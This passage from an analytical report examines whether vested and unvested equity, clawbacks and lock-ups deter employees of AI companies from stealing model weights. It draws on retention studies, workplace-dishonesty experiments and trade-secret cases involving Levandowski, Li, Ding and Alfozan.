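California takes almost the opposite approach. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code makes most non-competes void, and since 2024 a companion section has made them void no matter where or when the employee signed. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the state's Supreme Court refused to let a company end a retired employee's pension because he had joined a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies with headquarters in San Francisco, so they could try to write Delaware law into their contracts. But California's Labor Code generally lets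 people who live and work in the state reject such a term unless their own lawyer helped negotiate it.

Even where these clauses are valid, they deter theft mainly by discouraging people from leaving for a rival. An engineer who joins a rival anyway forfeits the vested shares, like the unvested ones, whether or not they take files.

### Recovering cash

A company needs a valid clawback term or a court judgment to recover money from shares that an employee has sold. Under Delaware law, courts review a repayment term no more strictly than one that cancels unvested benefits (Littler 2024). But Section 221 of California's Labor Code forbids employers from taking back wages they have paid. It is less settled how far this protects vested shares and the money from selling them.

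A company can still sue a thief despite these protections. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, it can seek compensation for its losses and for what the thief gained, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. If the thief stole model weights, the company could use a judgment to collect the cash as well as the shares. But lawsuits can take years, and the thief may spend the money or move it abroad before the company wins.

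### Evidence that vesting keeps people

There is good evidence that employees care about unvested shares, but most of it comes from research on why people stay in their jobs.

The economist Paul Oyer set out to explain why large firms give shares to employees who can barely affect the share price. In his example, cited by Chang (2001), a new business graduate who creates $1 million of value for a multibillion-dollar company might personally gain less than a dollar through stock options. Employees who own shares also bear little of the damage from a theft. If a theft reduced the value of a $1.5 trillion company by $10 billion, the fall in the share price would cost an engineer with $6 million of shares only $40,000. Share ownership therefore gives employees little reason to protect the company's secrets unless they would forfeit the shares.

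*Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (Oyer 2002, published in a journal in 2004) models shares as a way of adjusting pay automatically. When an industry does well, rival firms offer more, but the employee's existing shares also rise in value, so the employer can keep the employee without renegotiating their salary. When the industry does badly, the shares lose value, but so do outside offers. Oyer told Chang that his argument did not apply to start-ups, where options are "very strong incentives".

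Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, tested several explanations for the practice against the sizes of real grants and the kinds of firms that made them. They rejected the idea that firms do it to make employees work harder. Their data were consistent with two other explanations, that options help retain staff and that they attract particular kinds of employee.

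*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) uses a change in US accounting rules to test more directly what executives do when they suddenly have less money to lose by leaving. From 2005, companies had to count unvested options as an expense, even options granted years before. To avoid the charge, 723 firms let their executives' options vest immediately. As a result, a chief executive who left could keep an extra $0.8 million of options on average, about a year's equity pay.

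Firms that chose to speed up vesting might have differed from others in ways that also affected departures. The study therefore used differences in when the rule took effect, which depended on when a firm's financial year ended, a date firms had set years earlier. Voluntary departures rose first among firms with the earlier deadline, and a year later among the rest. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options that vested early raised chief executives' voluntary departure rate from 5 to 21.2 per cent. Among a wider group of top executives, turnover rose from 8.8 to 21.3 per cent. The effect was larger for those whose options would otherwise have taken longer to vest.

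The effect on ordinary employees appears to be smaller and mostly temporary. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) tracked turnover at workplaces whose companies made large option grants to a broad group of staff. During the three years when the options were vesting, annual departures were lower by about 2 per cent of the workforce. If a firm normally loses 20 per cent of its staff a year and half of them hold options, that is a fifth of the departures among option holders. Departures fell only when the stock market had risen since the grant, which suggests that the money at stake caused the fall. In the fourth year, once the options had probably vested, 87 per cent of the reduction disappeared.

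In *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026) studied individual employees and found that option holders were 88 to 239 per cent more likely to quit shortly after a vesting date. If 1 per cent of them normally left in a month, about 1.9 to 3.4 per cent would leave in a month just after vesting. Those who responded to the vesting schedule delayed leaving by three to five months.

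### Why retention is not deterrence

People who resign are certain to lose their unvested shares, while people who steal and stay lose them only if the employer suspects them. If an engineer has $1.5 million unvested and thinks there is a one-in-five chance of getting caught, resigning costs $1.5 million in shares, while stealing and staying costs an average of $0.3 million. The shares therefore give the engineer five times as strong a financial reason to stay as not to steal.

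Resigning is also legal and common. The retention studies measured how people choose between two acceptable jobs, and none of them measured theft. They support one part of the argument for deterrence, that employees notice forfeiture and change their plans to avoid it. They don't show whether an employee with a buyer for the weights would respond the same way to a loss that might never happen.

Vesting could still reduce theft indirectly, because employees sometimes take files when they change jobs. Aldatmaz and colleagues mention the loss of intellectual property as a cost of turnover. If options mostly delay departures, though, they probably delay these thefts rather than prevent them, which helps when the stolen material goes out of date quickly. But vesting may also keep a resentful employee who would otherwise have left in a job with access to the weights for another year.

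### Grants, share sales and lock-ups at AI companies

OpenAI's stock pay averages about $1.5 million per employee, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis described in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. That is more than seven times what Google paid in 2003, the year before it went public. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets aside $50 billion for employee stock program* cites a report that a new pool of shares, together with those already issued, would give employees about 26 per cent of the company. Individual awards may differ widely from the average, and SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* found no standard award in the company's hiring materials.

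Shorter vesting cliffs give new employees ownership of some of their equity sooner. Andrew Ho joined OpenAI's technical staff in late 2025 and left about eight months later with roughly $700,000 of equity, according to *OpenAI前员工刚跑路就喊话：要套现就赶紧套，别等IPO* (量子位, 2026). Under the old twelve-month cliff, he would probably have left with nothing from his joining grant.

Employees have received much larger sums through company share sales. About 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). Around 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, and the others received about $8.3 million on average. Sellers had to have held their shares for two years. In Anthropic's 2025 buyback, current and former employees with at least two years' service could sell up to a fifth of their shares, for no more than $2 million each, according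 to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) reports that staff at the two companies had cashed out $14 billion through share sales by June 2026.

Anthropic's listing replaced these occasional sales with a public market, but a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time, still holds back most of the shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the planned releases, which cover staff and some other shareholders:

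| When holders may sell | Maximum number of shares released |
|---|---|
| First trading day | 316 million |
| Four dates over the following 76 days | About 1.3 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
| After the next quarter's results, or 180 days after the prospectus if earlier | 3 billion |

More shares are released for sale after each of the two sets of results. After the first two chances to sell, most employees must also use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many must wait 60 days after making a plan before they can sell. The aim is to prevent insider trading.

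A lock-up delays an employee's access to the money in vested shares, but the employee still owns the shares after a dismissal unless another term makes them forfeitable. It may help a company that discovers a theft quickly, because more of the thief's wealth will still be in shares that a court can freeze.

### What changes the amount at stake

A rising share price increases the value of unvested shares without any new grant. Anthropic bought shares from staff at $25.91 in April 2026, and the price was $88.30 in November, on the second day of public trading. An employee who held 10,000 unvested shares on both dates had about $259,000 at stake in April and $883,000 in November. The amount can also fall quickly. The same holding was worth $1.115 million when the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading.

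Employees may also value the shares at less than the market does. Ho urged his former colleagues to sell when they could, because he thought the valuations of leading AI companies were more likely to halve than to double. Someone who shares that view would value $1.5 million of shares that vest over the next few years at less than $1.5 million.

A share sale turns vested shares into cash but leaves unvested equity unchanged. In the example, a private company with the power to cancel vested shares could have taken $6 million from the engineer before any sale. After the engineer sold all the vested shares, the company could take only the $1.5 million in unvested equity unless it went after the cash. The engineer would also have $4.5 million in the bank, before tax, and could more easily bear losing the rest.

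A rival can remove the cost of leaving, at least on paper, by offering the engineer $1.5 million of new shares to replace the unvested ones. The new grant may take longer to vest, but a rival with no cliff can start delivering shares almost at once. NDTV Profit reports that in summer 2025 Meta began offering senior researchers at other AI companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases up to $1 billion. Forfeiting $1.5 million of unvested shares would be a minor expense for anyone with an offer of that size. More than 20 OpenAI employees left for Meta, and OpenAI responded with one-off bonuses, some worth millions.

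An engineer who takes files to a rival and receives a replacement grant there could lose those unvested shares if the theft is discovered. A rival that did not want stolen material would probably dismiss the engineer, but one that wanted the files could keep the engineer on, or promise in advance to cover any losses.

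## Experiments and field studies on pay and dishonesty at work

Researchers have measured theft and cheating directly in factories, shops, call centres, hospitals and at police checkpoints. Most of it was small and repeated, such as taking tools home or recording a telephone call that nobody made. Higher pay could reduce such behaviour because workers have more to lose if they are caught, because they feel better treated, or because a better-paid job attracts more honest people. Only the first of these effects is deterrence in the sense of *b* > *pL*, and few studies can separate it from the other two.

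### Pay cuts and pay rises

An American manufacturer of small mechanical parts lost two large contracts and cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of its plants. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) compared theft at those plants with theft at a third, where pay stayed the same. Greenberg randomly chose which of the two plants with pay cuts would get a full explanation. At that plant, the company president spent about 90 minutes showing charts of the firm's cash flow, saying how sorry he was and answering questions. At the other, a vice president announced the cut in about 15 minutes and offered to take one or two questions.

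Every week, head-office staff calculated the percentage of tools, supplies and other stock that was missing and not explained by causes such as sales, waste or normal use. Losses did not differ significantly among the three plants before the pay cut. During the cut, they averaged 8.9 per cent at the plant given the short announcement, 5.7 per cent at the plant given the full explanation and 3.7 per cent at the plant where pay had not changed. Theft fell again once the company restored full pay.

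The cut cost each worker about a week and a half's pay. Anyone who expected to stay for years still had almost as much to lose from dismissal as before, so a weaker deterrent can't explain much of the rise in theft. Resentment explains more of it. On a scale from 20 to 90, workers' ratings of how fairly the company paid them fell from 57 to 40 after the short announcement, but only from 61 to 60 after the full explanation. Theft also rose somewhat at the plant given the full explanation, where some workers may have wanted to replace the lost money. Greenberg could not tell whether people took things they could use or only wanted the company to suffer.

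The study covered only 143 workers with complete records. Theft was measured only for whole plants, so the evidence about explanations rests mostly on a comparison between two plants, assigned by a coin toss. Different local attitudes to stealing could have produced the same gap. The workforce also changed during the pay cut. Twelve of the 52 workers still at the plant with the short announcement resigned, compared with one at the other two plants combined, and some may have stolen before they left.

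Even if pay cuts provoke theft, pay rises might not prevent it. *Can Wages Buy Honesty?* (Chen and Sandino, 2012) used two sets of store-level data to compare convenience stores' wages with what competing stores paid for similar work. The Journalist's Resource describes a sample of more than 251 stores and 31 chains. Stores that paid relatively well lost less stock and cash. This pattern remained after the researchers allowed for differences in staff, monitoring and the local economy, according to the University of Illinois' *Higher retail wages correlate with lower levels of employee theft*. Chen and Sandino also found signs that co-workers were less likely to steal stock together where relative wages were higher, which matters for any security system that relies on two people watching each other.

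*Paying for Employee Honesty*, published in strategy+business, reports that reduced theft offset almost 40 per cent of the cost of the wage increase. A store that spent an extra $10,000 a year on wages would recover nearly $4,000 and would need other benefits, such as lower staff turnover, to justify the rest.

These wages were not randomly assigned. A capable manager might pay well and also monitor the till closely, in ways the data did not record. Higher wages may also attract more honest applicants. If that is why generous pay works, increasing the share grant of an engineer who already works at a company would do little to prevent theft.

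### An unexpected bonus

For *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) hired 81 people through a Chicago job board to make fundraising calls for a charity during a single shift of two and a half hours. These workers had almost no job to lose, so any effect of higher pay on them probably had little to do with the fear of dismissal.

The call lists mixed past donors with strangers from telephone directories, and callers were instructed to call everyone in order. Only 0.6 per cent of calls to strangers led to a reported pledge, compared with 7.1 per cent of calls to past donors. A caller who wanted a high total therefore had a reason to skip the strangers and invent a result for each. If the caller marked a stranger as not at home, a colleague on a later shift would supposedly have to try the number again. After the callers had left, the researchers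 checked the phones to see which numbers they had dialled.

The researchers randomly assigned applicants to different pay arrangements, which callers learned about only when they arrived. The table leaves out 17 people who could choose between the fixed wage and the contest, 16 of whom chose the fixed wage.

| Pay | Callers | Faked at least one call to a stranger | Faked a call so that a colleague would have to make it |
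|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of $12 an hour | 16 | 50% | 31% |
| $8 an hour, plus $8 for whichever of two callers raised more | 16 | 94% | 63% |
| The same contest, with an unexpected extra $8 an hour for both callers | 32 | 69% | 47% |

The contest made cheating much more common, and the unexpected bonus partly reversed the increase. The prize was $20 for the shift with or without the bonus. Callers who received the bonus had $20 more to lose if the employer refused to pay cheats, but they had little reason to expect anyone to check. Flory and colleagues therefore think the callers were returning a favour. Callers with the bonus also raised more money and wrote more helpful notes for later shifts.

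That fits Dickens and colleagues' suggestion that loyalty depends partly on what an employer has already done for someone, but the evidence is thin. If two more of the 16 callers in the plain contest had behaved honestly, the cheating rate there would have been 81 per cent, not far above the 69 per cent in the bonus group. The actual difference between the two groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The separate fall in cheating at a colleague's expense could easily have been due to chance.

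A share grant also differs from this bonus because the engineer negotiates it before joining and may see it as payment for skill, or as what any rival employer would have offered. Gratitude may last for an evening but not through four years of vesting. Half the callers on a fixed wage faked a call even when there was no prize to win, although some of these may have been mistakes. People evidently break minor rules partly for reasons that changes in pay can't easily address.

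### Pay and the chance of getting caught

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues tested economists' rational cheater model, in which employees weigh the gains and risks of cheating, at a telephone fundraising company with 16 call centres. Callers earned more when they reported more successful calls, so they could gain by claiming pledges that nobody had made. The company checked by phoning back some of the supposed donors. During the experiment, it varied the number of discovered false claims it reported to the call centres. This made auditing appear to become stricter or laxer, while the company kept its own count of the actual cheating.

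A significant fraction of callers cheated more when audits seemed rarer, as the model predicts, but many others did not react. Those who cheated more tended to think the employer treated its staff badly. The findings help explain why firms monitor so much, since some employees do respond to the chance of getting caught. A single average for the effect of monitoring obscures the difference between employees who respond to it and those who don't.

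That experiment changed the audit rate rather than pay. In theory, the effect of pay should depend on the audit rate. In Becker and Stigler's model, an official refuses a bribe *b* if the job pays at least *b*(1 − *p*)/*p* more than the official's next best option, where *p* is the chance of detection. Suppose the bribe is $1,000 and the officials' jobs pay between $500 and $2,000 more than they could earn elsewhere. If the chance of detection is 90 per cent, a premium of $111 is enough, so they all refuse. At 1 per cent, the required premium is $99,000, so they all accept. At 50 per cent, it is $1,000, so the better-paid officials refuse and the others accept. Differences in pay therefore affect behaviour only when the chance of detection is in the middle range.

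Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, studied the public hospitals of Buenos Aires. In 1996 the city government began comparing what the hospitals paid for basic supplies. These goods differ little between sellers, so an unusually high price suggests that the buyer is taking a kickback or not looking for a better deal. Prices fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months of the crackdown. They later rose, but stayed 10 per cent below their original level.

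During the first phase, when buyers had most reason to expect scrutiny, their wages made no difference to the prices hospitals paid. In the later phase, when scrutiny had probably eased to a moderate level, a 10 per cent higher wage went with prices slightly more than 2 per cent lower. The two researchers inferred the strength of auditing from the timing of the crackdown, so other changes between the phases could partly explain the result. Still, few other studies come as close to testing how pay and detection work together.

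Evidence from Ghana appears to show the opposite. In 2010, its government doubled police salaries, partly to reduce bribe-taking on the roads, while other officials' pay and police pay in neighbouring countries stayed the same. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang used records of more than 2,100 truck trips, covering over 45,000 occasions when an official could have demanded a bribe.

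The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a group that was not. If police bribes rose from $10 to $14 a trip in Ghana and from $10 to $11 across the border, the method would attribute the $3 difference to the salary rise, on the assumption that bribes in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

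According to the estimates, police put more effort into collecting bribes after their salaries rose, the bribes were larger, and drivers paid more in total. DRG Links' *Do higher salaries reduce corruption?* adds that police forced a smaller percentage of the trucks at their checkpoints to pay, but stopped enough extra trucks to outweigh that reduction.

Differences in the risk of detection probably explain much of the contrast. Buenos Aires had a crackdown, and a hospital purchase leaves a recorded price that an auditor can compare with other hospitals' prices. Cash handed to a police officer at the roadside leaves no such record, and Ghana's pay reform had no comparable crackdown. If officers thought they had almost no chance of getting caught, doubling their salaries would have given them little extra reason to stop.

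Low detection would explain why bribes did not fall, but not why they rose. Perhaps relatives and superiors expected a share of the officers' higher pay, or the officers came to expect a higher standard of living. These are guesses, and neither fits the rational cheater model well. The Ghana comparison also differs from the Buenos Aires one because the whole police force got a rise at once, whereas in Buenos Aires some buyers earned more than others at the same time.

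Wider reviews disagree about how strong the link between pay and corruption is. *Money matters*, an article on public-sector wages and corruption, calls the empirical link "surprisingly weak" and cites comparisons between countries that found little or no correlation. The International Growth Centre, which funds research on developing economies, sees more evidence for the link. Its *Can raising salaries reduce police corruption in Ghana?* contrasts Ghana with many comparisons between countries and laboratory studies in which higher pay reduced corruption.

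*Money matters* counts a study of Romania by Borcan and colleagues (2014) among those that found an effect. As in Greenberg's factories, the clearest evidence comes from a pay cut. The government cut public-sector pay by 25 per cent in 2010, and results in an important school-leaving exam then improved at public schools compared with private ones. The researchers took this as a sign that underpaid teachers were accepting more bribes to let pupils cheat.

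*Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper, also describes the earlier evidence as mixed and offers wage inequality as an explanation. Its comparison of countries suggests that raising public wages can reduce corruption where those wages are fairly equal, but may increase it where they are very unequal. National statistics are a poor guide to behavior inside a company, but pay at AI companies is also very unequal. An early researcher's shares may be worth hundreds of times those of a recent recruit with access to some of the same systems.

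### Fair treatment without higher pay

Workers at the two plants with pay cuts in Greenberg's study lost the same percentage of their wages. If the difference in theft between the plants was due to the explanation, then an explanation that took about an hour of a company president's time prevented about three-fifths of the extra theft. Greenberg's 1993 laboratory experiment had a similar result. Students who received only a curt explanation of their pay rate took excess money more often than students who received a thorough one, according to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*.

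He later asked 270 customer service employees at a large company to stay an hour late to fill in a survey, and to pay themselves $2 from a bowl of pennies. CU Times' *Turning to Ethics to Prevent Employee Theft* (2002) reports that people who had been through the company's ethics programme took less than others, as did people who were told that the money belonged to their manager. The sums were tiny, with the less scrupulous employees taking up to ten cents too much. Still, it seems to be easier to steal from an organisation than from a person one knows, and a company worth more than a trillion dollars is a very impersonal victim.

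Fair procedures can matter even when staff think the pay itself is unfair. *Correlates of Employee Theft* describes a survey of workers at 18 fast-food restaurants that had a problem with theft. Workers' views on how fairly managers made decisions and on how wrong it was to steal helped to explain how much theft they had seen. Their job satisfaction and their views on whether rewards were fair did not. The survey covered theft by colleagues, so it can't show that the people who felt unfairly treated were the ones stealing.

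The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has applied similar ideas to insider threats. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore and colleagues (2016) argue that employers rely too much on restricting, watching and punishing staff, and should also give them reasons to act in the organisation's interest. These "positive incentives" are mostly management practices rather than bonuses, and are meant to make employees absorbed in their work, close to their colleagues and confident that the organisation values them and treats them fairly.

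A survey of organisations that were trying to manage insider threats covered how they treated their staff and how often they had insider incidents. Organisations with more supportive practices reported fewer incidents.

A survey like this cannot show whether support prevented incidents. The incidents could have made staff feel less supported, because an organisation may restrict and question its staff after a theft. Good managers might also produce both a pleasant workplace and sound security. Respondents may judge their employer more kindly when nothing has gone wrong, and they can count only the incidents that somebody noticed. A better test would introduce supportive practices at some randomly chosen sites before others and compare the results. Because serious insider thefts are so rare, the trial would need a very large number of sites or a more common outcome to measure, such as staff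 copying files against the rules.

Together, the factory study, the call-centre audit experiment and the surveys give some reason to think that a sense of unfair treatment makes dishonesty more likely. This complicates the use of forfeiture as a deterrent. OpenAI's threat to vested equity in its exit documents gave departing staff more to lose but also a grievance. An employer that uses forfeiture harshly may raise *L* while making some employees more willing to steal. If harming the company became worth $500,000 to an engineer, and the probability of detection were 0.2, the company would need an extra $2.5 million of unvested shares to offset it.

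### From repeated petty theft to one very large theft

The findings from shops, factories and call centres may not apply directly to the theft of model weights, where the thief's potential gain is much larger. Chen qualified her findings in a similar way, telling Security Magazine that they probably apply to firms where the payoffs from stealing are "not disproportionately high relative to potential wage premiums."

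Suppose a shop assistant earns $1 an hour more than rival stores pay, or $2,000 over a working year, and considers stealing goods worth $20. A year of that premium is worth 100 times as much as the goods, so if being caught means losing it, a detection probability of just over 1 per cent makes the expected loss larger than the gain. An engineer with $1.5 million of unvested shares who receives a $10 million offer is in the opposite position, because the payment is worth more than six times the shares.

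Repeated thefts give an employer more chances to catch the thief, which helps a shop more than an AI company. A shop assistant who steals once a week, with a 2 per cent chance of getting caught each time, has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.98<sup>52</sup>) of getting caught within a year, and could lose the job over any one of those thefts. An engineer who copies the weights once, with the same chance of getting caught, faces only that 2 per cent risk. Repeat offenders also learn from experience how closely the employer is watching, as the callers in Nagin's study did when the audit rate seemed to change. Someone planning a single theft has to guess, so what the company tells its staff about monitoring may matter more.

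The studies are therefore a better guide to the theft of know-how than of model weights. Linwei Ding took Google's documents in many separate uploads, and each one gave the company another chance to notice.

The relationship between pay and detection should also hold for theft of valuable technology, because it does not depend on the size of the theft. Extra pay does little if employees think nobody will catch them. The Buenos Aires results suggest that it can also add little when scrutiny is so close that almost everyone already behaves honestly. But the gain from stealing model weights may be so large that even strong detection leaves a few people tempted. The level of scrutiny at which extra pay stops helping would then be higher than it was for hospital supplies.

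Resentment probably also motivates theft of valuable technology, at least among people who want to hurt their employer more than they want money. They may find a larger theft more attractive because it does more damage. The evidence for this is indirect, since Greenberg's workers took tools and supplies, and most of them may never have considered anything worse.

People who commit small offences often stop well short of serious ones. In the charity experiment, callers could improve their chances of winning by striking past donors off the list before a rival could telephone them, but the charity would have lost valuable contacts. In the 3,301 cases where a caller had not dialled a past donor's number, the caller marked the person in a way that removed them from the list only 0.6 per cent of the time. The contest had no measurable effect on how many callers did this at least once. If engineers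 are similar, most of those who would pad an expense claim would never consider selling the weights, and a change in pay that affects petty dishonesty might not alter how many would sell them.

An average effect can also be less reassuring for an AI company than for a shop. Halving theft halves a shop's losses, but an AI company loses control of its weights if just one insider succeeds. Suppose 500 people could copy the weights and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 39 per cent. Better pay that halved each person's probability would reduce the company's risk to about 22 per cent. Cutting the number of people with access to 50, without changing their pay, would reduce it to about 5 per cent.

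## Well-paid employees accused or convicted of taking technology

The workers in those experiments could gain a few dollars or some tools. Engineers at technology companies can gain far more, and several have ended up in court while holding, or just after selling, large amounts of equity. Four cases show how the thefts, proven or alleged, related to the engineers' pay. Courts convicted Anthony Levandowski and Linwei Ding, both of Google, of stealing trade secrets. The accusations against Xuechen Li of xAI and Abdulrahman Alfozan of OpenAI remain unproven.

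### Levandowski and Li: large payments, then departure

Levandowski helped start Google's self-driving car project, which later became the company Waymo. Google gave the project's staff a special bonus plan whose payments grew with the project's estimated value, and Levandowski's payments came to more than $120 million. Bloomberg reported in 2017 that the plan had made several veterans so rich that they no longer needed the job.

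Waymo said in a 2017 lawsuit against Uber that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files from the project's design server on 11 December 2015, including circuit designs for its laser sensors. He resigned on 27 January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company. Uber agreed to buy Otto that August in a deal worth about $680 million, according to press reports. Waymo also said that Google made its last multimillion-dollar payment to him shortly before Uber announced the purchase, so Google still owed him a large sum when he took the files.

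Even a $120 million bonus can look small compared with what a founder might gain. If Levandowski had thought he had a one in twenty chance of losing all of it, his expected loss would have been $6 million, less than 1 per cent of the reported price of Otto. He would have received only part of that price, and the files may have added little to it, but they would have outweighed the expected loss if they had added more than $6 million to his share.

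Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts in 2019. In March 2020 he pleaded guilty to one, for taking a document that tracked the project's progress, and admitted that he had meant to use it to benefit himself and Uber. Judge William Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Alsup refused to let him serve the time at home, saying that would give "a green light to every future brilliant engineer to steal trade secrets." President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had begun the sentence.

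Google sought money from Levandowski in a separate arbitration. The panel found that he had broken his agreements with the company, and he ended up owing $179 million with interest and costs, more than his entire bonus. He filed for bankruptcy. During the negotiations over Otto, Uber had promised to cover certain claims that Google might bring against him. Uber later resisted paying, but it covered a substantial part of the debt under a 2022 settlement. Such a promise removes much of the financial risk of stealing technology, provided that the new employer keeps it.

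Li had less money than Levandowski, but he allegedly took files even closer in time to a payment. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) describes him as one of the company's first 20 or so engineers, with access to all the technology behind its Grok models. He joined in February 2024 and received options and shares. In summer 2025, xAI arranged two sales of his shares, the second at his request, because it "wanted to retain him." The table gives xAI's account of the next few weeks. The discovery date comes from Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*.

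| Date in 2025 | Event, according to xAI |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Li receives more than $4.7 million from the first sale |
| 25 July | Li receives $2.2 million from the second sale and copies company files to a personal system |
| 28 July | Li resigns, having already accepted a job at OpenAI |
| 1 August | Li signs a form certifying that he has returned all company material |
| 11 August | xAI discovers the copying |
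| 19 August | Li is due to start at OpenAI |

xAI discovered the alleged theft 17 days after Li received the last payment, too late to withhold any of the $7 million.

The complaint does not give the value of Li's unvested equity. If his joining grant vested evenly over four years, about 65 per cent of it was still unvested after his 17 months of service. But he was about to lose that part by resigning, whether or not he took any files.

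Judging by the dates, Li may have waited for the cash before copying anything. The dates also fit a simpler explanation, that he sold the shares he could and took files because he was leaving for a new job. The share sales may have made leaving easier without affecting whether he stole.

xAI alleges that Li deleted logs and renamed files to hide the copying, and that he later admitted it in a handwritten document with his lawyer present. At a hearing in September 2025, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that the lawyer also warned that parts of the order could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. The judge issued the order the same day.

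xAI separately sued OpenAI and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again, this time permanently, on 15 June. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained any xAI secrets, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reports.

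Those rulings did not decide whether Li copied the files. In February, Lin wrote that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees, according to heise online's *No plausible claim*. If xAI's account and OpenAI's are both accurate, Li gave up a job at one leading AI company and never started the job he had accepted at another.

### Ding: a year of uploads

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

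If Ding's joining grant followed the usual four-year schedule, about three-quarters of it had vested when the uploads began, and all of it by the time he left. Google normally gives engineers further grants, so he probably still had some unvested shares. But the joining grant would have deterred him less and less as the theft went on.

Axios reported that he began copying soon after a Chinese start-up offered him a job, but later accounts say the copying came first. NDTV Profit dates his talks with the start-up, Rongshu, to around June 2022, some weeks after the first upload. According to the 2024 indictment, the start-up offered him about $14,800 a month, or $178,000 a year, plus a bonus and shares. As a Google engineer, he may well have been earning more already.

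The larger attraction for Ding was probably owning a company. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan boasted of experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." Someone who hopes to own a successful company may care little about an extra year of Google shares.

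Ding also had reason to think he could avoid detection. According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them. Prosecutors say he had an intern use his Google identity card to make it look like he was in the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan. He kept uploading files for almost a year without being stopped, which probably made getting caught seem less likely to him.

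The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a state talent programme only in late 2023, after the uploads. The case is therefore better evidence of theft for a business venture than for a foreign state.

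On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The following month, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

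The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that the publicity and the damage to Ding's career were enough to deter others. His lawyers said he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and might have to leave the United States. Chhabria thought a sentence without prison would be too lenient, partly because it would not deter others.

The defence's argument about careers has some merit. If a public conviction reduced an engineer's earnings from $400,000 to $150,000 a year, the engineer would lose $2.5 million over ten years, ignoring interest and tax. That is more than ten times what Ding has to pay in restitution and fines.

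The earlier example of an engineer with a $2 million grant assumed that dismissal would cost the engineer $0.45 million in future earnings. If the loss is $2.5 million instead, the reservation bribe after twelve months rises from $0.99 million to $1.40 million, a larger increase than doubling the share grant would produce. This assumes that every discovered theft becomes public.

The threat of career damage can also deter people who have already decided to resign, because they still have a reputation to lose. This threat is weaker for someone like Ding, who planned to run his own company in another country and may not have expected to need another job in Silicon Valley.

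### Alfozan: staying until the shares vest

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 with a salary of $385,000 and an equity grant of $2.2 million, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors say he often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to return to Saudi Arabia and join a new AI initiative there. He agreed, but said he would not leave until his stock vested.

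Many employees with a job offer wait for a vesting date, so that reply is not suspicious on its own, and an employer could not use such a remark to identify thieves. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* notes that the court filing does not state whether the royal told the suspect to record anything.

If prosecutors are right, though, Alfozan stayed at OpenAI for his unvested shares after he had decided to leave. Prosecutors say he recorded dozens of meetings during September 2026. A delay like the three to five months in Gong and colleagues' study would give a disloyal employee more time with access to the company's secrets.

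Alfozan also had a lot to lose. If his grant vested monthly over four years, about $1.56 million of it, valued at the share price when he joined, was still unvested at the end of September. He probably could not have sold the vested part, because OpenAI's October 2025 share sale was open only to people who had held their shares for two years.

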